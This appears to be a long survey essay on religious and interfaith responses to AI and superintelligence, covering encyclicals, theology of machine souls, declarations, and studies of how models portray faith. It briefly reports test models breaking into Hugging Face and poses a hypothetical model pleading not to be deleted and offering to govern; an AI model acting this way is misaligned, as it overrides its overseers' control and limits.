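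Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, gives the fullest defence of Leo's priorities in CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*. He argues that billions of dollars and countless hearings have gone into preventing a hypothetical AGI disaster, while algorithms already decide who gets credit, work and medical care, often with no appeal. He calls the fear of AGI "science fiction" and wants money for better AI testing, tracing minerals that forced labourers may have mined, and fighting misinformation.

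Jensen is right that people are already being harmed, but he doesn't show that attention to future dangers reduces attention to present ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about extinction did not reduce concern about immediate harms. The same may not be true of Congress, because legislators have less time than survey respondents. The label "science fiction" is also less convincing now, because two months after the encyclical OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face.

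This silence most weakens what Leo says about work. He holds that people develop and express their dignity through work, and that financial help cannot become the only response to poverty. For those whom AI displaces, he recommends retraining, among other measures. Retraining makes sense if machines take some jobs, but it offers little if they can do nearly all jobs more cheaply than people. Leo XIII wrote in 1891 that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital", and workers used employers' dependence on them to win better treatment. AGI might end that dependence. By Leo's account, people without work would keep their dignity, but they could no longer withhold their labour to make others respect it.

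Some Catholics answer that critics expected a different kind of document. Sister Susan Francois told Field that *Magnifica Humanitas* is "not about AI" but about protecting the human person. ChinaTalk's writer points out that *Rerum Novarum* appeared more than a century after the Industrial Revolution began, so Leo XIV was quick by comparison. Both are fair replies to the complaint that he should have covered everything. They are less convincing about extinction, which would leave no time for a later encyclical and no survivors to rebuild, as Nehemiah and others rebuilt Jerusalem. Levin calls the encyclical a strong start and hopes Leo will write another, on AGI, in the next few years.

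## Protestant, Latter-day Saint, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist accounts

Leo's encyclical does not mention AGI, but American evangelicals had written about something close to it seven years earlier. In 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, published its *Evangelical Statement of Principles* on AI. The signatories, mostly pastors and professors, expected AI to "far surpass many human abilities", though the best language models at the time could barely keep a short story consistent. They added that they did not fear what was to come.

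Believers who expect the same kind of AGI can still disagree about whether a machine could have a mind or soul, whether AGI has a place in sacred history, and how they should respond to it. They disagree within religions as well as between them, so no single author can speak for a tradition.

### Souls and machines in Protestant statements

The 2019 statement denies that a machine could be a person. It says that only God creates life and that technology is incapable of moral agency, and concludes that people must never hand their moral responsibility to any AI "that will ever be created". It calls for human oversight or review of every lethal action that AI carries out or makes possible. It also opposes letting even a very advanced AI govern, on the grounds that God gave that authority to human beings alone.

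Southern Baptist leaders took the same view of machines in Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026), which concerns sermons, counselling and privacy rather than AGI. Those subjects may be closer to what worries their congregations. In a Lifeway survey, 61% of American Protestant churchgoers said they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

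*Image and Artifact*, a Protestant statement in 24 articles, gives a fuller argument that engineers cannot produce a soul with circuits. It holds that a child's body comes from its parents but its soul comes directly from God, so if even parents cannot produce a soul, engineers certainly cannot.

Alan Turing had answered this argument in 1950. He pointed out that parents do not usurp God's power when they have children, and suggested that engineers who built thinking machines would likewise be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". This is a good reply, because even if only God can give souls, he could still give one to a machine that engineers build. A Protestant can answer that scripture speaks of God giving souls to human beings and never to machines, but the case against machine souls then depends on how to read the Bible rather than on any fact about circuits.

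*Image and Artifact* also rejects the inevitability claim. It argues that God, not "an impersonal technological inevitability," governs history, including the rise of every technology. This argument doesn't show that people could stop AGI, since God might have ordained it.

### The same verses, read with alarm and with calm

Many American evangelicals also ask where AI fits in biblical prophecy. Their usual framework is dispensationalism, which the Anglo-Irish preacher John Nelson Darby developed in the 1830s. Dispensationalists divide history into eras and expect the Antichrist to rule the world for a few years, until Christ returns and begins the last era, a thousand-year reign on earth.

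In *Is AI the Antichrist?* (2026), Greg Laurie, who leads a large church in California, does not think AI is the Antichrist, because he believes the Antichrist in the Bible is a man. But he thinks AI may well play a part in the last days. Bryan Smith is more alarmed in Endtime Ministries' *The Race to Build a God?*, which starts from Mark Zuckerberg's complaint that some rivals talk as if they were "creating God". Smith is more afraid that a few institutions will control AI than he is of the machines themselves, and he too says that AI does not fulfil any prophecy. Joseph Mattera is much calmer in The Christian Post's *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026). All three writers rely on many of the same biblical passages.

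| Passage | Grounds for alarm | Grounds for calm |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis 11, the Tower of Babel | Smith sees the first united rebellion against God and a pattern for the last | Mattera stresses that God stepped in and stopped the builders |
| Matthew 24:22 | Nobody would survive the days Jesus describes if they ran their course | Mattera stresses that God cuts those days short |
| Revelation 13:14–15, an image that speaks and has people killed | Laurie thinks robots and AI make this much easier to imagine | Laurie says that the Antichrist himself is a person |

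Some writers both warn about AI and reassure readers. Harrison House's *Will AI Usher In the Beast System?* describes AI as a throne under construction for the beast of Revelation, then tells readers not to fear the machines because God has built in ways to reset them.

The prophecy of the speaking image makes sense without AI, which weakens Laurie's point that it was hard to fathom not long ago. Its first readers may have understood it easily, because talking statues were a known trick. The Greek writer Lucian described a second-century prophet who made a snake god talk by running a tube of cranes' windpipes to its head and having an assistant speak into the other end.

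The calm reading has a different weakness. God could keep a promise not to let humanity perish even if few people survived. Mattera himself cites the Flood, which only eight people survive in Genesis. A Christian could therefore rule out extinction and still have good reason to try to prevent a disaster that would kill billions.

Dispensationalism also fits badly with the turning-point claim. It divides history into a before and an after, but it holds that God has fixed the order of events, so AGI could be a sign of the end, but human decisions about it could not change what happens. The duties that follow are mostly personal. Laurie, who uses AI himself, warns people not to turn to it instead of God for wisdom, companionship or a sense of right and wrong. Smith's reading also has a political consequence, because someone who expects the Antichrist to inherit a world government will probably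 distrust a global treaty on AI, as Peter Thiel does.

The New Testament scholar N. T. Wright, a former bishop of Durham, has little patience for this debate. The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026) reports that when a podcast host asked whether the Antichrist could be an algorithm, he called it "a very American question". The discussion had begun with a listener in Washington who feared superintelligence, thought of Babel, and wondered whether her faith was too weak. Wright answered that people in the 1950s had been just as frightened of nuclear war. He believes that God limits the damage people can do, but he said that people, made in God's image, are still responsible for God's world, and that a Christian should refuse to hand that responsibility over to AI.

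### British evangelicals on extinction

British evangelicals considered the danger from AI in September 2026, after a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance of it killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The five scientists and ministers in Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* disagreed about how seriously to take such warnings. Gavin Merrifield, who runs Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that became cautious just as their share prices looked shaky, although he accepted that AI puts a good deal at risk. John Wyatt thought fears of extinction "overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially if malicious people used them.

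David Watts, a biophysicist, went furthest, calling the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on a materialist view of the world. But the American signatories of 2019 were not materialists, and they expected machines to surpass people at many things, because a machine can outperform a person without having a soul. Watts also argued that robots need electricity while people do not, and that rival superintelligent factions would probably destroy one another. Neither point is very reassuring. Today's eight billion people depend on electricity for much of their food and clean water. Humanity lived without it for millennia, but the population was still below two billion in 1900. A war between superintelligent factions could also easily kill people who were not involved.

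David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, and Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, both brought up the Tower of Babel. Wilkinson used the story to explain why people look to technology for fame, fortune and security apart from God. He thought utopian companies and fearful politicians were both exaggerating. Jackson saw overreach in the story but also hope, because God's plans for humanity continue after the tower.

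Some Christians think the greater danger is that people will trust AI too much. Wyatt belongs to the AI Christian Partnership, whose guide for churches names two main risks: losing the ability to think critically and turning AI into a spiritual authority (Evangelical Focus, *Artificial Intelligence is not just another resource*, 2026). In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), the scholar who blogs as religionprof likewise worries less about a sentient AI rebelling than about people treating something they made as divine. The two dangers are connected, since people who revere a system are less likely to notice that it is failing or to switch it off.

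### A Latter-day Saint apostle in Athens

Gerrit W. Gong belongs to the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, one of the governing bodies of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. He spoke at a summit on AI ethics in Athens on 26 May 2026, the day after the Vatican released Leo's encyclical. Unlike Leo, Gong (2026) mentioned both AGI and superintelligence in *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility*. He said that, whatever people call it, AI may equal or surpass human ability at many cognitive tasks within two to five years.

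This forecast is cautious because he said "may" rather than "will" and "many" tasks rather than "most". His evidence is thin. He told the audience that AI agents reach about 50% of human accuracy after 14½ hours, which seems to garble a common measure of progress, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Completing half of all 14-hour tasks is much more impressive than being half as accurate as a person.

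Gong explained his church's teaching about the soul by quoting the *Doctrine and Covenants*, one of its books of scripture: "the spirit and the body are the soul of man". According to the same book, intelligence "was not created or made, neither indeed can be". Read literally, that would rule out artificial intelligence in the deepest sense, since not even God makes intelligence. But Latter-day Saints also believe that God organised the world from existing matter instead of creating it from nothing, and that spirit is a very fine kind of matter. They therefore cannot argue, as *Image and Artifact* does, that no maker can produce a soul because makers only rearrange existing things and do not create from nothing. Some members are much more hopeful about technology than Gong. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, an independent group founded in 2006, thinks technology may be one of the means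 by which people become like God.

The first duty on Gong's list is to protect human moral agency, the freedom to choose between good and evil. In a Latter-day Saint scriptural story set before the creation of the world, Satan offers to save every soul, but God rejects him because the plan would destroy that freedom. Gong did not tell this story in Athens, but it explains why his church might object even to a perfectly benevolent AI, since one that made everyone behave well by deciding for them would be doing what Satan proposed.

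Gong also wants people to keep the ability to pause before making a decision, though he did not ask companies to pause development. He quoted Ken Jennings, the quiz champion who lost to IBM's Watson computer, as saying that a major difference between him and Watson was that he could hesitate. A better example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged a satellite system's report of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm.

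His other proposals are harder to combine with the first. Gong wants AI to have a moral compass, with reasons as well as rules, and he would have it learn from scripture, peace treaties, Nobel lectures and Cinderella. But the better a machine's moral judgement becomes, the more tempted people will be to let it decide. Gong answers that AI should support human effort without replacing it. Deseret News (2026) reports that at an earlier summit in Rome he called AI neither the sum of all problems nor the solution to them. He is more concrete about power, warning that AI concentrates information, technology and capital, and saying that neither companies seeking profit nor governments seeking votes should set its moral direction alone.

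### The golem in Jewish law and legend

Jewish scholars have discussed artificial people for well over a thousand years. The Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b) tells how the fourth-century rabbi Rava created a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man did not answer him, Zeira concluded that his colleagues had made the man and told him to return to his dust. Later writers called such a being a golem, and many took its silence as the sign that it lacked a human soul.

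The rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked in a responsum, a written ruling published in 1712, whether a golem could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. His ancestor Elijah of Chelm was said to have made one. Ashkenazi saw an argument for counting it, because the Talmud treats a child as belonging to the person who raises it, and a righteous man's golem might be his offspring in a similar way. He decided against it because Rabbi Zeira destroyed a golem in the Talmud, and would not have done so if it could serve a holy purpose. Ashkenazi did not consider this murder, because he read the biblical ban on bloodshed as protecting only a person formed inside another person.

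A chatbot would easily have passed Zeira's test of speech, but it can never pass Ashkenazi's test of birth. Because that test requires a person to have formed inside another person, it would also exclude a baby brought to term in an artificial womb, and hardly anyone would conclude that killing the baby was permissible. Jewish law could make an exception for that case, but this would imply that birth was a proxy for something else, such as human descent.

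The legends also include an early problem of control. In a seventeenth-century version, Elijah's golem grew larger every day until he became afraid of it. He got it to bend down and rubbed out the first letter of the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", on its forehead, leaving *met*, "dead". This stopped the golem, but by then it was so large that the clay fell on him and killed him.

Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, retold a medieval story that bears more directly on whether to build AGI at all. The prophet Jeremiah and his son make a man, who immediately warns them that people will now worship them in place of God. He tells them how to undo him, and they do. Jeremiah concludes that people should learn this art to know God's power, but should not practise it. For researchers, that amounts to a rule that they may study how to make such a being but should not make one. The rule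 would be hard to keep in an industry where research consists largely of building the systems being studied.

Golem stories are about the skill and piety of particular makers, and they generally have no place in Jewish expectations of the Messiah. Not all of them forbid making a golem, since the Talmud does not criticise Rava for making one. When Israel's Weizmann Institute got a new computer in 1965, Scholem suggested calling it Golem Aleph, or Golem No. 1. At its dedication he asked the machine and its maker to develop peacefully and not destroy the world.

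### Trust and stewardship in Islam

The Quran says little about what a spirit is. It tells Muhammad to answer those who ask that the spirit belongs to God's command and that they have received only a little knowledge (17:85). In another verse, Jesus shapes a bird from clay and breathes into it, and it becomes a real bird "by God's permission" (3:49). A well-known hadith, a report of Muhammad's words, warns that on the day of judgement God will tell the makers of images to bring their creations to life, and they will be unable to. Together these texts suggest that no engineer could give a machine a soul, but they leave open whether God could allow it to have one. A Muslim who takes 17:85 seriously might also hesitate to say much about what is going on inside a machine.

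The Quran teaches that only God knows when the world will end (7:187), which is a good reason not to use AGI to date it. Islamic teaching about the end also includes a false messiah, the Dajjal, and a beast that comes out of the earth and speaks to people. Readers could easily find AI in such passages, as American preachers find it in Revelation.

Islamic writers have more to say about duty. In one Qur'anic verse (33:72), God offers a trust, the *amana*, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They are afraid and refuse it, but human beings accept. In another (2:30), God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth, and they object that this creature will spread corruption and shed blood. Many modern Muslims translate *khalifa* as God's steward or deputy and derive from it a duty to care for the world. The Sudanese scholar Ja'far Sheikh Idris argued in 1990 that the word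 instead means a successor, and that God, who is never absent, needs no deputy. The verse about the trust supports much the same duty without depending on the disputed translation.

A trustee, unlike an owner, must answer to somebody else. Islamic law generally does not let a person looking after someone else's goods pass them to a third party without the owner's permission. If people hold the earth on similar terms, they can use AI as a tool but cannot transfer their responsibility to it, however well it might do the job. N. T. Wright reached the same conclusion from the story of Eden. The verse in which the mountains refuse the trust adds a reason for modesty, because it calls the human being who accepted it unjust and ignorant.

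Amana Raquib and colleagues turned such ideas into proposals for AI in *Islamic Virtue-Based Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They start from the objectives of Islamic law, which the eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali listed as protecting religion, life, intellect, family and property. Protecting the intellect is the traditional reason for banning wine. It might also count against an AI that left its users unable to think for themselves, even if they liked it and its answers were never wrong. The list is less helpful when the objectives conflict, as when a surveillance system protects lives by intruding on families' privacy. Jurists would then have to rank the objectives, and they disagree about the order.

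Islam also has an account in which dignity does not depend on ability. Gong quoted the Turkish scholar Recep Şentürk, who uses the term *adamiyyah* for the view that everyone has inviolable rights simply by being human. A machine that surpassed people at every task would not reduce those rights or acquire them.

### Buddhist minds without a fixed self

Most Buddhist schools deny that people have a permanent soul, so they cannot object that machines lack one. In *The Questions of King Milinda*, an ancient dialogue, the monk Nagasena asks the king whether his chariot is its axle, its wheels or its frame. It is none of them, and "chariot" is only a convenient name for the parts when they work together. Nagasena says the same of himself, because a person is a changing collection of body, feelings, perceptions, intentions and consciousness, with no separate self that has them.

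This leaves open the possibility of a machine mind but does not settle whether one exists, since a chariot also has no self and nobody thinks it feels anything. Traditional Buddhists also hold that consciousness arises from earlier consciousness and continues from one life to the next, so a machine would need more than the right parts to be conscious. In conversations with scientists published in 1992 as *Gentle Bridges*, the Dalai Lama would not rule out that a computer might one day become a suitable basis for such a stream of consciousness. *Faith meets code* (Drake and Emmer de Albuquerque Green, 2026) reports that he was still discussing AI in March 2026, when he met researchers from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori went further in *The Buddha in the Robot*, arguing that robots have buddha-nature, the potential for awakening. But some Buddhists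 believe that grass and stones have it too, so his claim doesn't necessarily mean that robots are conscious.

AGI is also less likely to be a unique event in a Buddhist account of history. Worlds form and perish over immense periods, and no single day of judgement divides history in two. AGI might change how much beings suffer, but by itself it would not end the craving and ignorance that cause suffering.

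*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), by Thomas Doctor, the biologist Michael Levin and colleagues, suggests building AI around the bodhisattva's vow to seek awakening for the sake of every sentient being. The paper defines care as concern to relieve stress, and it measures a mind partly by how far its concerns reach in space and time. A bacterium responds to sugar a short distance away, while a person may worry about the next century. Someone who takes the bodhisattva vow takes on concerns without any limit. Doctor and colleagues think the vow would make machines more intelligent as well as kinder, because pursuing a wider goal requires understanding more of the world.

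The link between care and intelligence is the weaker half of the proposal. Wide concerns may require intelligence, but a very intelligent system could have narrow ones. Chess programs, for example, are superhuman at a single game. The vow is also dangerous if a machine interprets it too simply, since the quickest way to end all suffering would be to end all life. Buddhists can answer that their first precept forbids killing. Yet a famous Mahayana scripture says that the Buddha, in an earlier life as a ship's captain, killed a robber who was about to murder 500 merchants, partly to spare the robber the consequences of the crime. A machine that learned compassion from this story might decide that it too could make exceptions, even though it would seldom know people's intentions as surely as the captain knew the robber's.

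Peter Hershock's *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021) is about a more immediate danger. Hershock fears that AI can do great harm even when it does exactly what its users ask, because systems that learn what people want and supply it without effort will strengthen the habits of attention and desire that Buddhist practice tries to loosen.

### A machine that asks not to be switched off

Suppose a company plans to delete a model, and the model produces text claiming that it is suffering and pleading to continue. The evangelicals of 2019 would say that the model has no worth of its own, and Ashkenazi's reasoning implies that deleting it would not be murder. A Buddhist who thinks a machine could become conscious would have to ask whether this model is conscious.

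The difference is smaller than it appears, because a being can suffer without having a human soul. Jewish law forbids causing animals needless pain, and Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, compared the golem to an animal in human form. Proverbs 12:10 praises the righteous man for looking after his animal. So a Christian or a Jew who became convinced that the model felt pain would have a reason to treat it gently, though not to give it rights equal to a person's. Belief in a soul changes how easily they could be convinced. *Image and Artifact* rules out consciousness in machines from the start, so its supporters would dismiss the model's plea however strong the evidence became. If they were wrong, and the company ran a million copies, the suffering could be enormous. A Buddhist who wrongly believed that the model could suffer might keep a dangerous system running because of its pleas.

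Stewardship matters more if the model offers to run the country instead. A believer in stewardship has a reason to refuse even if the model is conscious, kind and better at governing than any minister, because ministers have no right to give that responsibility away. The Buddhist belief that people have no fixed self provides no such reason. A Buddhist could in principle accept the offer if the model would relieve more suffering than human rulers do, but would then have to consider, as Hershock does, how being looked after so well would affect people.

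## Joint declarations by religious leaders and scientists

People can agree on what nobody should build even if they disagree about whether a machine could suffer. Since 2020, religious leaders, scientists and some companies have tried to put such agreements in writing. The first was the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). Leaders from many more religions later signed it in Hiroshima, as the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) describes. In September 2025 a group of mostly secular experts met at the Vatican to write *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an appeal to Pope Leo XIV and other leaders. The *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October, as Fortune (2025) reported. In July 2026 Nobel laureates meeting at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), usually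 called the Rome Declaration.

| Declaration | Who backed it | Main demands | AGI or superintelligence | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Call, February 2020 | Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency, Italy's innovation minister | Transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, security and privacy | Mentions neither | None |
| Hiroshima signing, July 2024 | Sixteen new signatories, at an event for eleven religions | The same principles, with an addendum on generative AI and an appeal against war | Mentions neither | None |
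| *Fraternity in the age of AI*, September 2025 | About fifteen drafters, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the papal adviser Paolo Benanti | No AI decisions over life and death, no legal personhood for AI, no superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent | Superintelligence | Proposes a treaty and an oversight body with enforcement powers |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | More than 71,000 signatures by July 2026, including Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Superintelligence | None named |
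| Rome Declaration, July 2026 | More than 200 people, many of them Nobel laureates | No automated nuclear launch, limits on self-improving AI, a coordinated slowdown, nuclear disarmament | Mentions neither | Proposes a treaty on AI in nuclear systems, and shared verification |

### From principles to prohibitions

Few companies would object to the six principles of the Rome Call. It says that AI systems must be explainable "in principle", which a company could accept while selling a system that nobody could explain. The Rome Call website now says that signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. This is a firmer promise than the one in the 2020 text, which provides for no inspector, deadline or penalty.

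Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* made the principles a little more specific. It says transparency means that users must be able to recognise machine-made text, images and sound immediately, and a regulator could test whether they can. Religion News Service (2024) noted that participants in Hiroshima focused more on how AI might help build peace than on any apocalyptic threat. However, their separate *Hiroshima Appeal* warned that governments might leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI.

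The Holy See Press Office claimed that the Call now represented most people on the planet, because 85% of people identify with a religion and leaders of all the major religions had signed it. That doesn't follow, since the leaders had not asked those billions of people, few of whom can have heard of the Call.

The Fraternity appeal was the first of these texts to include an outright prohibition on superintelligence. It called for no development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Future of Life Institute used the same words less than six weeks later. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had helped to draft the appeal, and Bengio, Russell and Benanti backed both texts. The two declarations are therefore weaker evidence of a spreading consensus than they appear, because much the same people wrote the first and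 promoted the second.

This prohibition specifies what must stop, but its condition for resuming, a "broad" consensus, is vague. Nobody has said whether that means 60% of scientists or 95%, or who would count them. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025) describes the drafters' debate over what "superintelligence" meant. A law would also need a substitute for the term, such as a limit on computing power, because nobody can be sure that a system is superintelligent before building it.

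The Future of Life Institute offered a poll as evidence of public support. The poll found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, and that 5% supported the present lack of regulation. The 64% is a clear majority, but it is far below the figure Tegmark gave when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

The Rome Declaration has the most precise rule, that an automated system must never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But a president could follow this rule and still launch in response to a false AI report of incoming missiles, with only ten minutes to decide. The signatories seem to have seen this problem, because they also ask states to lengthen decision times and give up launching on warning. However, the treaty they propose would ban only the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear systems, a description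 no government would apply to its own systems.

The signatories also oppose "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor and halt it. A company could comply by keeping one employee in the process and installing an off switch. The coordinated slowdown they call for would cost companies much more, but they give no speed or date for it. The declaration's precise demands are mostly cheap to meet and the expensive ones are vague, which may be why so many different people could sign it. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part in the meeting.

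### One rule, different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of how people with incompatible beliefs can support the same rules. In what he called an overlapping consensus, each citizen accepts the same political principles for moral reasons drawn from their own beliefs, and nobody has to accept anyone else's reasons. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win.

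Religious toleration in Europe began as such a truce, with many Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century putting up with each other only where neither side could win. Today a Catholic may defend religious freedom because faith has to be free, and a sceptic because nobody can prove which religion is true. Both would still defend it if their own side gained a majority, so the arrangement no longer depends on the balance of power.

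The signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* also give different reasons for signing. The Future of Life Institute quotes Russell as saying that AI developers themselves see a significant chance of human extinction. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls the creation of superintelligent machines dangerous, unnecessary and "immoral". Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, fears for "our common humanity".

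Rawls's contrast suggests testing this agreement by asking whether it would survive a change in circumstances. A company that supported a slowdown only until it could overtake its rivals would be keeping a truce. If scientists found a reliable way to control superintelligence and the public approved, Russell's stated objection would no longer apply, but Moore could still think it immoral to build. The signatories agree about what to do now but might disagree sharply later.

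Rawls was also writing about the basic principles of a whole society rather than one rule about one technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term "incompletely theorized agreement" fits better. It covers two kinds of agreement. People often settle a particular question without agreeing on a theory, and they also accept abstract words while disagreeing about particular cases. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is an agreement of the first kind. The phrase "human dignity", which appears in several of the declarations, often produces the second.

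### Agreeing on dignity and disagreeing about a patient

Suppose a Catholic bishop, an Orthodox rabbi and a human-rights lawyer have all signed a declaration that AI must respect human dignity. A woman is dying of a disease that has paralysed her breathing, and an AI system runs her ventilator. She is conscious and asks for someone to turn the ventilator off.

The lawyer thinks dignity means respecting the patient's choice, so the hospital must turn off her ventilator. The bishop thinks her life has the same worth however ill she is. He may still agree, because Catholic teaching lets patients refuse treatment whose burdens outweigh its benefits. He would object if she asked for a lethal injection, which the lawyer might support. The rabbi may hold that switching off a working ventilator wrongly hastens death. He might still accept a ventilator on a timer, since declining to restart it is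 different from switching it off. Israel's 2005 law on dying patients provides for timers for this reason.

Appeals to "dignity" have not settled any question about her treatment. The Fraternity appeal's narrower rule, that AI must never make life-or-death decisions, is more useful. All three can accept it because it leaves the decision to humans without specifying what they should decide. It would prevent the system from turning off her ventilator based on its own forecast.

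But this rule also has hard cases. An implanted defibrillator detects a deadly heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds, without human approval. If AI controlled the device, a literal reading of the rule would forbid it, and patients would die waiting for a doctor. The drafters surely did not intend that, so they would need an exception for machines that act to save the person they are attached to. They would also have to say whether the exception covers a machine that decides a shock is no longer worth giving.

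### Testing how AI models treat religion

Some religious leaders wanted evidence about the models as well as declarations. At a summit in Rome in October 2025, Gerrit Gong, a Latter-day Saint apostle, introduced a plan for universities to test how accurately AI models portray faith. Tyler Deaton, whose American Security Foundation sponsored the summit, hoped to give each model a letter grade. He said many deserved an F, according to Deseret News (2025), though the universities had not yet built the test.

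The resulting group is the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). Deseret News (2026) lists its member universities as Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist university has joined so far, although CEFE-AI (2026) has invited other faiths to contribute questions.

The main study, by Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, tests whether models mention religion at all when people ask for advice about their lives. It worked like this:

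1. The researchers drew questions from about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, added some of their own, and arrived at a pool of 343. One was "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?"
2. They surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each rated ten questions by how far they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders.
3. They compared these ratings with the behaviour of AI models and kept the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch.
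4. They put those 150 questions to 27 models. One of the 27, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all the answers, including its own. Any mention of religion counted, even a suggestion to meditate.

On average, the AI models mentioned religion in about 8% of their answers. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports that for questions about grief, people expected religion to be mentioned 59% of the time, but the models mentioned it 16% of the time. For questions of personal ethics, the figures were 45% and 5%. David Wingate said the models suggest talking with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, "but not with a pastor, a rabbi, an imam".

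The third step exaggerates the gap by measuring it on the 150 questions with the greatest mismatch. The survey also asked what people would expect in a conversation between "two ordinary people", which is different from what they want from a machine. Respondents gave "How old is the universe?" a high score. Wingate and colleagues fault a model for answering 13.8 billion years without mentioning creation stories, but most people who ask that question probably want the number.

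The scoring has problems too. In one published example, a model advised someone troubled by past mistakes to consider talking to a "spiritual advisor", but the judge recorded no religious content. Wingate and colleagues also contradict themselves about grief, listing it in one place among the topics where models mention religion most and in another among those where they mention it least.

The correlation between people's expectations and the models' behaviour is better evidence. It was only 0.26 across all 343 questions, so how strongly people expected religion in an answer would explain about 7% of the variation in whether models mentioned it. The models therefore seem to be poor at recognising when religion is relevant, even if the size of the gap is unreliable. Wingate and colleagues do not call this anti-religious bias, and they want models to offer religious help as one option without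 assuming that the user is a believer.

A companion study by Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, examined how models respond to people considering conversion. A simulated user told each of 20 models that they had belonged to one religion all their life and felt drawn to another. The researchers tested all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, and a judge model scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). A model's asymmetry for a religion is its average score when people join minus its average when they leave, so averages of 5 and 3 give an asymmetry of 2. A model that averages 5 in both cases has no asymmetry, even though it encourages conversion both into and out of the religion.

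Every model showed some asymmetry. On average they favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Claude models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while the others tended to encourage it. Six people checked a sample of 28 replies and largely agreed with the judge.

Whether this is unfair depends on whether fairness requires equal warmth towards every religion, which might mean leaving out relevant facts about some of them. For example, one model warned a Jewish user that the Jehovah's Witnesses have a "well-documented history of failed prophecies". The warning is discouraging, but the group's publications did raise expectations about 1975, among other dates, that were not fulfilled. Israelsen and colleagues recognise this difficulty and decline to say whether the asymmetries amount to bias. Anyone who built Mundie's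 trust adjudicator would have to decide such questions for all its users.

Later tests assess the quality of advice. Kadous and Olsen's *JaleesBench* (2026) examines whether a model's advice to Muslims upholds the faith they profess, and *FaithfulBench* (2026) does the same for other traditions. Assessing advice is more useful to a believer than counting mentions, but it could penalise a model for helping someone who has honest doubts.

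### Whether signing changed what companies did

Critics call it "ethics washing" when companies sign principles to look responsible. When the Rome Call appeared, Fortune (2020) pointed out that critics had already accused the Partnership on AI, another group that included Microsoft and IBM, of trying to weaken regulation. Signing also required little change from IBM, since IBM says its own principles already included all six of the Rome Call's.

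Facial recognition is a fair test of the Rome Call's influence, because the Call singled it out as needing regulation. In June 2020, less than four months after signing, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law governing it. Amazon, which had not signed the Call, suspended police use of its own system the same week. All three companies were responding to protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd. The Call probably did not cause IBM's and Microsoft's decisions, though it may have made them easier.

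IBM's and Microsoft's later conduct was mixed. Reporters revealed in 2023 that IBM had won a contract worth about $70 million for a British biometric system that would offer facial matching to police and immigration officials. IBM replied that the system was not for mass surveillance. Microsoft did act on a principle, but only after the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft cut off some services to the unit in September 2025. Trinity College Dublin's *Dr Abeba Birhane joins world leaders at AI summit at the Vatican* (2025) reports that Birhane, one of the drafters of the Fraternity appeal, argued that same month for confronting the use of AI by governments and big companies for mass surveillance.

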